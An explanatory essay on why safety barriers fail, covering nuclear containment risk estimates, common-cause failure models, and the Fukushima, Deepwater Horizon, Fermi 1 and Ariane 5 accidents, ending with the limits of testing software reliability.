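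The fuel tubes in a reactor core contain zirconium, which reacts rapidly with steam above about 1,100°C and releases hydrogen. The amount of zirconium in the core therefore limits how much hydrogen this reaction can produce. In the Three Mile Island accident, about half of the zirconium reacted. The hydrogen burned inside the containment and raised the pressure by about two atmospheres, which the building withstood. According to Beyea and von Hippel, some other containments then in use would not have survived a fire of that size.

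The designers sized their buildings for a design-basis accident, one that a plant must formally be able to withstand, rather than for these maxima. For the containment, this was a loss of cooling water, perhaps from a broken pipe, in which the core overheats for a while and releases a good deal of radioactive material, but emergency pumps flood it before it melts. The designers therefore chose the strength of the last barrier on the assumption that the emergency cooling would work.

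### How the last barrier lost its independence

The AEC's outside safety advisers warned that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might melt through the vessel, then through the concrete floor of the containment, and continue into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the core would be heading downward, as if toward China. The molten fuel might also cause a steam explosion if it touched water, or release substances that would explode.

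In 1966 the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The task force reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable and that the emergency cooling designs were reliable, but that if a reactor lost its coolant and the emergency cooling failed, the accident could breach the containment. Walker and Wellock regard this second finding as a milestone in reactor regulation, because the AEC could no longer assume the containment building would hold whatever happened to the core.

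The effect on the risk is easiest to see by writing out the chance that a broken pipe leads to a large release:

$$P(\text{release}) = P(\text{cooling fails}) \times P(\text{building fails} \mid \text{cooling has failed})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the emergency cooling fails in one pipe break out of a thousand. If the building then fails one time in a hundred, a large release follows one break in 100,000. But if a melted core always breaches the building, a large release follows one break in a thousand, and the building has not reduced the odds at all. Ergen's group had said only that a breach was possible, so nobody knew how likely the building was to fail once the core melted.

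One response would have been to build stronger containments. Beyea and von Hippel describe an AEC committee, probably Ergen's, that recommended only "a small-scale, tempered effort" on ways of coping with a melted core. The committee thought effective designs might need a lot of basic research and might not be feasible at all. It also thought the AEC could rely for the time being on existing safeguards, mainly the emergency cooling. The AEC agreed and continued to license large plants.

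There was a reasonable case for this, because cooling that stops a core from melting also protects the containment and a very expensive reactor. But unlike a wall, an emergency cooling system has to detect the loss of water, start its pumps, open its valves and get new water to the core. Its designers have to understand the accident in enough detail to predict how water and steam will behave in a vessel that is emptying.

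The AEC had little experimental evidence that they did. It had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s to study losses of coolant, but the project suffered from weak management and reduced funding, and the AEC moved some of the money to a newer type of reactor it was keen to develop. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Idaho site ran preliminary "semiscale" tests. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break.

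The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real one, and the channels that directed the water were very different. The result therefore could not show that the emergency cooling in a real plant would fail. But it was evidence against the methods of calculation, because the investigators had not expected it and the AEC was relying on such calculations to show that full-size systems would work.

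The AEC's regulatory staff took the result seriously but did not think existing designs were fundamentally flawed. In June 1971 the AEC published interim criteria that in effect limited the heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power. It also tried to keep news of the tests from spreading, even to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC then decided to hold public hearings.

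Containment design came up again in 1972. Some manufacturers were using pressure suppression, in which steam from a broken pipe condenses as it bubbles through a pool of water or passes over ice. Such a building can be much smaller, and one in Beyea and von Hippel's comparison has an eighth of the free volume of a large, dry containment. But a melting core also produces hydrogen, which does not condense, so a pool that handles steam very well does little about that gas.

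Steven Hanauer, a senior member of the AEC's staff, recommended that the agency discourage further use of pressure-suppression containments because of their safety disadvantages. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive in some ways and praised dry containments for their "brute simplicity", but he rejected the recommendation. He wrote that pressure suppression had become conventional wisdom and that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power", since it would cast doubt on plants that already had licences. Neither the AEC nor its successor, the NRC, banned the design, and Hendrie later became the NRC's chairman.

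### How often would the building fail?

Eighteen years after Hendrie's memo, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) gave detailed estimates of how containments would perform at five plants, chosen to include the basic types of containment in the United States. For each plant, it estimated the conditional containment failure probability, the chance that the containment fails given that the core has been damaged. This is close to the $p_i$ of the earlier formula, the chance that the barriers fail once an accident has begun.

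They paid most attention to early failure, which happens before or at about the time the molten core breaks out of its vessel. A building that holds longer gives radioactive particles time to settle, the sprays time to wash them out of the air, and people nearby time to leave. The averages below come from a later part of the same study, the NRC's *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage* and the chapter that follows it.

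| Plant | Type of containment | Chance of early failure after core damage | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | Large, kept below atmospheric pressure | About 1% | Molten core spraying out under pressure; steam explosion |
| Zion | Large and dry | About 1% | The same |
| Sequoyah | Pressure suppression, with ice | About 12% | Sudden pressure when the core breaks out, partly from burning hydrogen |
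| Grand Gulf | Pressure suppression, with a pool | About 50% | Burning hydrogen |
| Peach Bottom | Pressure suppression, with a pool | About 56% | Molten core melting through the steel wall |

The containments that rely on condensing steam did worse than the two large ones, as Hanauer might have expected, though not all of them were weaker. Engineers designed Surry's large containment for a pressure of 45 pounds per square inch above atmospheric, and analysts expected it to fail at about 126. Peach Bottom's smaller steel shell could take about 150 when cool. But molten core could run across the floor and touch the steel. Heat also weakens steel, and at 1,200°F the analysts expected the shell to fail at only 45.

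At Grand Gulf the pool could make a hydrogen fire more likely. In the most likely type of power failure, its water would still be cold, so it would condense the steam and leave a hydrogen-rich mixture that ignites easily. The plant had igniters to burn off hydrogen before it built up, but they would have no power. Peach Bottom avoided the problem because its operators kept the containment full of nitrogen, in which hydrogen cannot burn.

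The containment buildings at Surry and Zion come closest to the lifeboat. Their engineers did not design them for a meltdown, but the buildings have enough space and spare strength to absorb many kinds of shock, including some that nobody foresaw. Surry's design pressure was based on a pipe break, and the building could probably withstand nearly three times that pressure.

All these percentages are rough. Because few meltdowns had occurred, the analysts combined computer models with the judgement of expert panels, and some of the estimates depended heavily on a single disputed process. When they assumed that molten core would not melt through the wall at Peach Bottom, the estimated chance of early failure there fell from 56 to 20 per cent. For Surry they also examined an extreme case, which they considered very unlikely, where a large part of the core sprays out at high pressure into a dry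 space. They estimated the chance of early failure in that case at about 30 per cent.

### Which plant is safer?

A low chance of containment failure does not by itself make a plant safe, because it says nothing about how often the core is damaged. Surry and Peach Bottom make a good comparison. The NRC's average estimate for core damage from faults inside the plant was 40 accidents per million years of operation at Surry, and only 4.5 at Peach Bottom, which had more ways of pumping water into the core and unusually reliable emergency generators. Multiplying by the chance of early failure gives

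$$\text{Surry: } 40 \times 0.01 = 0.4 \qquad\quad \text{Peach Bottom: } 4.5 \times 0.56 \approx 2.5$$

early failures per million years. Peach Bottom damages its core about nine times less often, but comes out about six times worse because its containment does so much less to help.

These figures leave out accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment, which may itself remain undamaged. Pipes must pass through the containment wall to carry away the reactor's heat. In one type of bypass, the valves between the high-pressure cooling circuit and a low-pressure pipe fail, and the pipe bursts outside the building. In another, a steam generator tube breaks, and radioactive water enters the turbine's circuit and can escape through relief valves on the steam line.

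The NRC estimated that core damage at Surry would lead to bypass in 12 per cent of cases, early failure of the building in 1 per cent, late failure in 6 per cent and no failure in 81 per cent. It judged bypass at Peach Bottom rare enough to ignore. Counting bypass as well as early failure raises Surry's figure to $40 \times 0.13 = 5.2$ per million years and leaves Peach Bottom's at 2.5, which reverses their ranking.

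It reverses again when one adds fires, which the NRC analysed separately. Fires would damage the core about 11 times per million years at Surry and 20 times at Peach Bottom. The NRC found that fires hardly changed the chance of early failure at Surry and caused no significant bypass there. At Peach Bottom they made early failure somewhat more likely, so using the ordinary 56 per cent for fires, if anything, understates the chance of early failure there.

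| Events per million years of operation | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage from faults inside the plant | 40 | 4.5 |
| Early containment failure | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Early failure or bypass | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Early failure or bypass, with fires added | 5.3 | About 14 |

The table is weak evidence about which plant is safer. The NRC's 90 per cent range for core damage from internal faults runs from 7 to 130 per million years at Surry and from 0.4 to 13 at Peach Bottom, so the two overlap. The NRC regarded the frequency of early failure or bypass as similar in the two kinds of reactor. The releases also differ in size. At Peach Bottom the pool may trap some of the radioactive material even after the containment fails, but if the break is in the part around the reactor, the pool won't trap what leaves the melted core later. The table omits earthquakes, partly because the experts disagreed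 so widely about them. One set of earthquake estimates gave Peach Bottom 77 damaged cores per million years, and another gave 3.

The table is more useful as a warning about relying on a low accident frequency. A low rate of core damage offsets Peach Bottom's weak containment, but the figure of 4.5 per million years counts only the accidents that the analysts had listed. The NRC advised caution about frequencies below 10 per million years, because events outside the study might matter more. Fires turned out to be such an event, with a core damage frequency more than four times that of all the internal faults combined. An omission like this matters less at a plant with a strong containment. If an analyst adds a new cause of core damage at Surry, only about one in a hundred of the resulting accidents leads to early containment failure, as long as they do not bypass the building.

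Bypass is the main weakness of the lifeboat argument as applied to reactors. The designer of a barrier can ignore the causes of an accident, but still has to know every route by which the contents could escape, and may miss some. The Reactor Safety Study, a major US assessment from 1975, recognised the danger from valves and low-pressure pipes but did not identify a broken steam generator tube as an important way for a severe accident to begin.

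### Raising the limit, or opening a valve

Later research strengthened the case for the large containments on one point. In 1990 the analysts had been unsure about molten core spraying out of the vessel under pressure and suddenly heating the air in the building. *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants* (Pilch, Allen and Klamerus, 1996) compared the pressure this could cause with the strength of each building, for 41 reactors with large dry containments or ones like Surry's. The chance of failure was below 1 per cent at every plant. For Surry and Zion, earlier work by the same method had found that the ranges of possible pressures and strengths did not overlap.

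This is close to what a shipbuilder does when counting passengers. The analysts chose scenarios that they expected to cover the worst cases and checked whether the building could withstand the load. Their answer also holds for accidents that nobody has described, as long as the pressure is no higher than in those scenarios. The building's strength does not reduce the risk of bypass, and the answer does not apply to Peach Bottom, where the main worry was a hole in the wall.

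If a containment building is not strong enough, its operators can let some of the pressure out. Beyea and von Hippel argued for filtered vents, which would use a large valve and an underground pipe to carry gas from the containment through beds of sand and charcoal. The beds would trap the most dangerous radioactive substances before the gas reached the open air. Beyea and von Hippel cite estimates of \$1 million to \$20 million per vent, for a plant that cost more than \$1 billion. Operators could also add a vent to an existing plant, so the NRC would not have to condemn the containments it had already licensed.

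The NRC's staff doubted that a vent would always be fast enough, because a hydrogen fire, or molten core falling into water, might raise the pressure too suddenly for any filter of realistic size. They also worried that operators would open the vent unnecessarily or that it might open by accident. Some radioactive gases pass through any filter, so the public might receive small doses more often in exchange for a lower risk of a very large one. Beyea and von Hippel thought this tradeoff was worthwhile, since those gases would contribute only about a thousandth of the dose from an uncontained meltdown. That seems right if the vent works as intended, though they admitted that an operator who opens it early must judge that nothing else will save the containment.

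Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf could both vent their buildings in 1990, but without filters of this kind. Venting cannot stop molten core from melting a steel wall. For accidents that began with a complete loss of power, the NRC estimated that after the core had melted, operators would vent the building and keep it from failing in only about 10 per cent of cases at Peach Bottom and 4 per cent at Grand Gulf.

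Peach Bottom's vents were more useful before the core was damaged. High pressure in the containment could shut valves that the cooling systems needed, and a burst containment could fill the surrounding building with steam and ruin its equipment. Operators could sometimes prevent a meltdown by venting to keep the pressure down. But they could not count on the vents in a power failure, and the most common route to core damage at Grand Gulf was a power failure that would at first leave operators without the electricity to open the vents.

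## Why do barriers fail in the accidents they are meant to stop?

An engineer who tested the vents at Grand Gulf on an ordinary day might well have found them reliable without learning how they would work in a power failure.

Safety engineers seldom rely on one safeguard. They use defence in depth, in which each level of protection is there in case the earlier ones fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the levels for a nuclear plant in its 2015 report on the Fukushima accident. The first level is reliable equipment for normal running. The second is equipment that returns the plant to a safe state after a disturbance, and the third is safety systems for managing an accident, such as emergency cooling. The fourth limits the damage once an accident has become severe.

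Much of the appeal of using several safeguards comes from multiplying their failure rates. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and they fail independently, both fail together in $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ of cases, or one time in 10,000. A third safeguard of the same quality makes it one in a million. Nobody could build a single device that reliable, or test it often enough to prove it, but three ordinary devices together seem to achieve it. The multiplication is valid only if the second safeguard is no more likely to fail when the first has failed.

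### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides for reliability engineers, Rausand and Lundteigen divide that reason into a root cause and a coupling factor. If a technician miscalibrates two pressure sensors, the root cause is the technician's mistake, and the coupling factor is that the same person looks after both. Other coupling factors are a shared design, room, procedure or environment, and shared software, because two copies of a program contain the same faults.

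K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used model of such failures in 1975. It has one extra number, the beta factor $\beta$, which is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of two safeguards fails with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \big[(1-\beta)\,q\big]^2 + \beta q$$

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared causes. With $q = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$,

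$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.000081 + 0.001 = 0.001081$$

which is one time in 925 instead of one in 10,000. Nine failures in ten are still independent, yet shared causes contribute about twelve times as much to the total as coincidences do.

Engineers often estimate $\beta$ with a checklist. The checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives values between 0.5 and 5 per cent for control logic, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for final devices such as valves. An older checklist, from 1987, gives values from 0.1 to 30 per cent, with most weight on operating procedures, followed by physical separation. For the two safeguards above, the lowest and highest values from the 1987 checklist would mean a joint failure one time in about 9,100 and one time in 328. The estimated risk can therefore depend heavily on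 how a checklist is scored, and Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary.

Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, used US reactor records to estimate a similar quantity, the share of failures in a pair of components that disable both. It was about 2 per cent averaged over all causes, but about 22 per cent for extreme environmental stress, meaning a passing condition that loads equipment far more heavily than usual. The 22 per cent figure is based on only 21 common-cause events between 2006 and 2020. Estimates of this type are often poor, and Wishart and colleagues consider about a quarter of the entries in the wider dataset too uncertain to use.

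They also object to treating these events as random. Debris that clogs a plant's water intake may both shut the plant down and disable the pumps needed to cool it afterwards, so an analyst should model the pump failures as consequences of the debris. An average $\beta$ obscures this link because it is taken over quiet days and storms together.

Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, and each fails independently in one test out of 100. If one in 200 real emergencies is a flood that disables both, they fail together in about one in 196 emergencies. No number of tests on dry days would reveal the flood risk.

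### One flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and the nuclear reaction in all three stopped as it should. The shaking was stronger than the designers had assumed, but the IAEA found no indication that it had affected the main safety features, and credits Japan's conservative approach to earthquake design. The earthquake also damaged the power lines to the site. Nuclear plants have diesel generators and batteries for when outside power fails, but a tsunami then flooded the site.

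| Safeguard | What happened | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | The supply lines failed | Earthquake |
| Diesel generators | All but one stopped supplying power | Flood |
| Batteries | Most of the supply to Units 1, 2 and 3 failed, and operators lost instruments and controls | Mainly the flood |
| Cooling | It stopped at Units 1, 2 and 3, and operators were slow to lower the pressure so that they could inject other water | Loss of power |
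| Containment vents | Operators opened them at Units 1 and 3, but did not succeed at Unit 2 | Loss of power made the vents hard to use |
| Containments | All three failed | Overheating after the loss of cooling |
| Reactor buildings | Hydrogen exploded at Units 1, 3 and 4 | Overheated fuel |

The earthquake caused only the first loss. The flood caused the next two, and the lack of power caused the rest. According to the IAEA, the water defeated the first three levels of defence in depth at once. This left the plant in a state its designers had never envisaged, so the means of limiting a severe accident were unavailable too.

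Venting released radioactive material and did not save the containments at Units 1 and 3. The hydrogen exploded in the buildings outside the containments. The hydrogen in Unit 4, which was not running at the time, most likely came from Unit 3 through shared exhaust pipes.

The loss of power also disrupted the plans for protecting the public. Officials had planned to use a computer model that projected radiation doses to decide on evacuation, but without power at the plant nobody could supply it with an estimate of the release. They ordered people to leave based on the condition of the reactors instead. The evacuation zone grew from a radius of 2 kilometres on the first evening to 20 kilometres by the next evening. Radiation forced the local emergency centre, 5 kilometres from the plant, to close within days.

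The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had some warning that such a large tsunami was possible. It had recalculated the flood levels with a method that Japanese experts agreed on in 2002. The results were higher than the original design allowed for, and TEPCO made some changes, which proved insufficient. It also ran trial calculations that went beyond the agreed method. One used a model of the offshore fault proposed by a government research body, and produced a much larger tsunami, with levels similar to those of March 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating the matter when the tsunami struck, and had added no further protection. No Japanese regulation required it to reassess such hazards.

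TEPCO did not need to predict the earthquake to anticipate the flood at Fukushima, since its trial calculation had already given about the right depth of water. The accident therefore does not seem to be one of Downer's epistemic accidents, in which engineers had good reason for a false belief, even though Japanese scientists had not thought a magnitude 9 earthquake credible off Fukushima. Earthquakes of that size had occurred in similar settings elsewhere. Anyone could also have asked what would happen if the rooms with the electrical equipment filled with water, without a theory of tsunamis. A burst pipe can flood a room, and the IAEA found that the plant's risk assessments had not considered flooding from inside either.

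### A blowout preventer that restarted the blowout

The designers of the Deepwater Horizon had prepared for the kind of accident that occurred. The rig's blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices on the seabed, was meant to close a well that had begun to flow out of control. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) examines why the preventer did not close the well.

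On 20 April 2010 the crew was preparing to leave the well so that another facility could produce oil from it later. Staff of BP, the well's operator, and Transocean, the rig's owner, misread a pressure test and concluded that cement had sealed the bottom of the well. The crew then began pumping in seawater to replace the heavy drilling mud, whose weight had been holding down the oil and gas. Both companies required two barriers, but they counted an open blowout preventer as one, assuming that the crew or an automatic system would close it in time. Because the cement was defective, the blowout preventer was the only physical barrier left.

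Oil and gas began entering the well at about 8.51 p.m., according to the Board's simulation, but nobody on the rig recognised this for more than forty minutes. At about 9.43 the crew closed an annular preventer, a rubber ring that squeezes around the drill pipe. It leaked, probably because the flow had eroded the rubber. About four minutes later they closed at least one pipe ram, a different type of seal, and it held. But oil and gas already above the preventer kept rising to the rig, where the first explosions began at about 9.49 and eleven people died.

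The explosions probably cut the power, communication and hydraulic lines to the seabed. If all of these were lost, an automatic system called the "deadman" was supposed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that can cut the drill pipe and seal the hole. Two control pods, blue and yellow, each held two computers, and any one of the four should have been enough to trigger the ram. If each computer failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would fail one time in 10,000.

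Both pods were miswired. In the blue pod, the fault had drained a battery that both computers needed, so neither could work. In the yellow pod, a crucial valve had two coils, either of which could open it, but they were wired to oppose each other, so the valve would have stayed shut with both powered. The yellow pod seems to have worked because of a second fault. By luck, a smaller battery had also run down, so only one coil received the command and the valve probably opened.

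The Board found that neither pod could have passed the manufacturer's factory tests in this condition. No one knew that both pods on the seabed had become unreliable. The rig's crew tested the parts they used every day, but at the time neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test the deadman system.

The blades then closed on a drill pipe that was no longer in the centre. In the Board's view, the pipe had buckled minutes earlier, when the pipe ram stopped the flow and the pressure inside the pipe rose far above the pressure outside it. Part of the pipe lay beyond the edge of the blades, so they punctured it without cutting it through, which reopened the well. If the Board is right, the pipe ram stopped the flow but also created the condition that made the blades fail.

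The explanation is still open to dispute. Hart Energy's *CSB Applies New Term to Explain Macondo Drillpipe Buckling*, a sceptical comment in the trade press, notes that the National Academy of Engineering had reached a different conclusion in 2011. It suggests that the rushing oil might have pushed the pipe upwards and bent it. In the Board's modelling, the force of the flow alone was too small to do this. The Board could not definitely rule out another theory, that the weight of the pipe above bent it after the explosion, and it calls its own account only the most likely one.

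Whatever bent the pipe, the redundant controls all operated the same pair of blades, which the manufacturer had not designed to cut an off-centre pipe. Another ram on the stack could cut thicker pipe but could not seal the well. Underwater robots triggered the shear ram again on 22 April, but the oil kept flowing. Engineers later raised, repaired and reinstalled the control pods, also without success. By then the well was flowing hard, and the Board warns that a flow can be too strong for a preventer's parts to close against.

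The oil ran for 87 days, until engineers closed a new cap on the well in July. The industry had foreseen a blowout, but its defence depended on closing the well early. Once that failed, the response teams had to find another way to seal it while the oil was flowing. For most of the drilling, the crew had used a thicker pipe that the blades could not reliably cut, which was a warning of sorts.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

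A safeguard started the accident at Fermi 1 in 1966. The reactor's liquid sodium coolant entered at the bottom and flowed up through the core. Late in the project, someone worried that a melted core would collect at the bottom in a mass compact enough to restart the nuclear reaction. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the builders added a cone of metal plates to spread out the molten fuel and lined it with zirconium to withstand the heat.

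At least one piece of the zirconium lining came loose, and the sodium carried it up against the underside of the core. The sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than the rest in June and 40 to 47 per cent hotter in August. Staff suspected faulty thermometers and moved some of the fuel to see whether the high readings moved with it. On 5 October two assemblies partly melted. According to Lochbaum (2013) in *Meltdown Proof*, later calculations and experiments indicated that the zirconium had blocked about 97 per cent of the flow to them.

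*Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi Reactor* (Tashimo, 1970) describes how workers removed the remaining lining before restarting the reactor. By then, engineers had concluded that the complete loss of coolant the lining guarded against was impossible. In the earlier formula, the lining reduced $p_i$ for an accident whose frequency $f_i$ was zero, and added a new accident to the list. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have prevented the new accident by asking what would happen if the lining broke loose. That seems fair, since asking this about one part is far less work than checking every combination of parts.

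The political scientist Scott Sagan made a more general case against extra safeguards after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* gives three ways redundancy can backfire: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

Common-mode error means that an added part can disable the others. With guards, the obvious danger is that one of them is working for the attackers. Suppose each guard misses an intruder one time in ten, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a traitor who can defeat the whole force. With $n$ guards, an attack succeeds with a probability of roughly

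$$P(n) \approx 0.1^{\,n} + 0.001\,n$$

The total risk is about 10 per cent with one guard, 1.2 per cent with two and 0.4 per cent with three. It rises very slightly with a fourth and reaches 1 per cent with ten. These figures are invented, but the total must eventually rise if every added guard brings a fixed risk to the whole system.

Social shirking happens when people take less care because somebody else is also checking. Two inspectors who work independently and each catch 90 per cent of faults would together miss 1 per cent. But if each relaxes enough to catch only 65 per cent, together they miss about 12 per cent, more than the 10 per cent one careful inspector would miss alone. Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because a safeguard is there. The Challenger launch fits this description, since managers went ahead in cold weather partly because there was a second O-ring.

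It is much less clear how common these effects are. Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggests other ways a larger guard force might do harm, for instance if guards stop believing that they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards and others as some evidence that the effects he describes occurred at some US nuclear plants after 2001. But he also argues, and says Sagan agrees, that such arguments show only that a site should think carefully about how many guards to have. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a simple guard force, and its results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In that model, common-mode error could make extra guards counterproductive, but overcompensation could not. A simulation like this can test whether the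 reasoning is consistent, but it cannot show how real guards behave.

### Would different safeguards do better?

The usual response to these cases is to use redundant safeguards that differ from one another, stand in different places and, where possible, need no power or commands. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend separation and diversity to weaken coupling factors, along with simpler designs that have fewer hidden links. The beta-factor model gives an estimate of how much this could help. The example below starts with the earlier pair of safeguards, each failing one time in a hundred, with 10 per cent of failures from shared causes.

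| Change to the system | How often every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 925 |
| Add a third safeguard of the same type | 1 in 999 |
| Make each of the two twice as reliable | 1 in 1,922 |
| Cut the shared fraction from 10 to 1 per cent | 1 in 5,050 |

In the model, a shared cause always disables every copy. In reality one copy sometimes survives, so the model understates the value of the third safeguard. Still, an engineer with money for one improvement would often do better to make two safeguards less alike than to buy another of the same kind.

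Fukushima offers some direct evidence that barriers can fail together when they share a weakness. The one diesel generator that kept supplying power, at Unit 6, was cooled by air, while most of the others depended on seawater. It and its switchgear escaped the flood, and operators used it to cool Units 5 and 6, whose cores did not melt. Two other air-cooled generators also stayed dry, but the flood submerged the switchgear that connected them to the plant. Their different cooling method didn't help because their switchgear was still in a place the flood could reach. After the accident, the IAEA continued to support defence in depth but called for more independence and diversity at every level. In 2013, Japan's new regulator introduced rules to prevent one cause from disabling all safety functions at once.

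The Deepwater Horizon accident only partly supports the reply. The pipe ram succeeded where the annular preventer had failed, probably because it closed faster and the flow had less time to erode its rubber. But it may also have bent the pipe, so two different devices can still interfere with each other if they act on the same object.

Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because it makes a plant more complex and maintenance errors more likely. A technician who services two different types of valve, for example, must learn two procedures. No experiment has compared otherwise identical reactors or oil rigs with and without diverse safeguards, so estimates of the benefit rest mostly on expert judgement, scattered failure records and a few accidents.

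Passive safeguards avoid one common weakness, dependence on electrical power. The large containment at Surry needs no command to resist a rise in pressure, and distance protected people who had left the area around Fukushima. The zirconium lining at Fermi 1 was also passive, with no motor, switch or software, but it caused the accident because its fastenings failed.

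## Can testing and backups show that software will stay within its limits?

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. The rocket had two guidance units, one in use and one running as a backup, so that a broken part in one would not end the flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes both units as healthy and traces the loss to an error in the software that both ran.

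### A backup with the same fault

Each unit measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the measurements to a main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The units were practically the same as those on the earlier Ariane 4. One of their software routines aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on earlier Arianes this let engineers restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, and the Board presumes that the engineers kept it because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

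The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format whose largest value is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. As its specification required after any such error, the unit reported a failure and shut down its processor. The main computer could not switch to the backup, because the backup had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern. The main computer processed this as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go.

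Shutting down makes sense when a part breaks, since the backup is unlikely to have the same break at the same moment, but it is a poor response to a design error when both units run the same program on the same flight. In the beta-factor model, the shared fraction for this fault was 100 per cent, so the second unit gave no protection against it.

The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected only four, to limit the load on the processor, and reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal speed. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's planned path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the guidance unit's specification. A ground test with simulated signals for that path would have exposed the error.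 The project simulated whole flights many times, but with software in place of the guidance units. It had originally planned to include the real units but dropped them in 1992.

The remedies in the European Space Agency's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. Switching off the routine prevents this particular accident. Keeping the sensor data flowing might also help with errors that nobody has found yet, although a sensor that really is broken could then mislead the main computer unless it also sends a warning.

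One safeguard on the rocket, its self-destruct system, did work. The broken links triggered it when the boosters tore away from the main stage, and the debris fell over about 12 square kilometres of mostly swamp and savanna. Like a reactor's containment building, the self-destruct system did not depend on anyone having predicted the software error.

### No wear and no margin

Hardware often fails because it wears out or breaks. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software does neither. Its faults are present from the start, and every copy contains them. Software failures look random only because the inputs vary, and eventually one of them triggers a fault. The software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4 because Ariane 4's flights never produced the input that triggered the fault.

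Small changes in input can also have large effects. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this especially important because engineers usually gain confidence in a physical structure by making it stronger than necessary. A bridge that has carried 40 tonnes will carry 39, and analysts could estimate how far above its design pressure the containment at Surry would hold. The Ariane routine, by contrast, handled 32,767 with no sign that it was near its limit, but could not handle 32,768. Software usually has no single measure of stress, like weight or pressure, that a tester could increase until the software fails.

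Checking that a program meets its specification is not enough either. The guidance unit's specification required the processor to shut down, and it did. A mathematical proof that the program matched the specification would have confirmed that behaviour.

### How long would the testing take?

Testers could instead treat the program as a sealed box, run it under realistic conditions and count the failures. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

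Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. As with accident-free years, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$, and a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $r$ once this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

$$e^{-rT} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
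|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours, or about 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 340,000 years |

The two 1993 papers made this argument with slightly different calculations. Butler and Finelli took a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, and asked how long a tester would wait on average for the first failure. With one copy of the system the answer is more than a million years, and with 10,000 copies running side by side it is 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the program. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another $t$ hours at

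$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Running software for a thousand hours without failure therefore justifies only an even chance that it will run for another thousand. Justifying an even chance of a billion hours without failure would take a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years, and an even chance is a much weaker standard than 95 per cent confidence.

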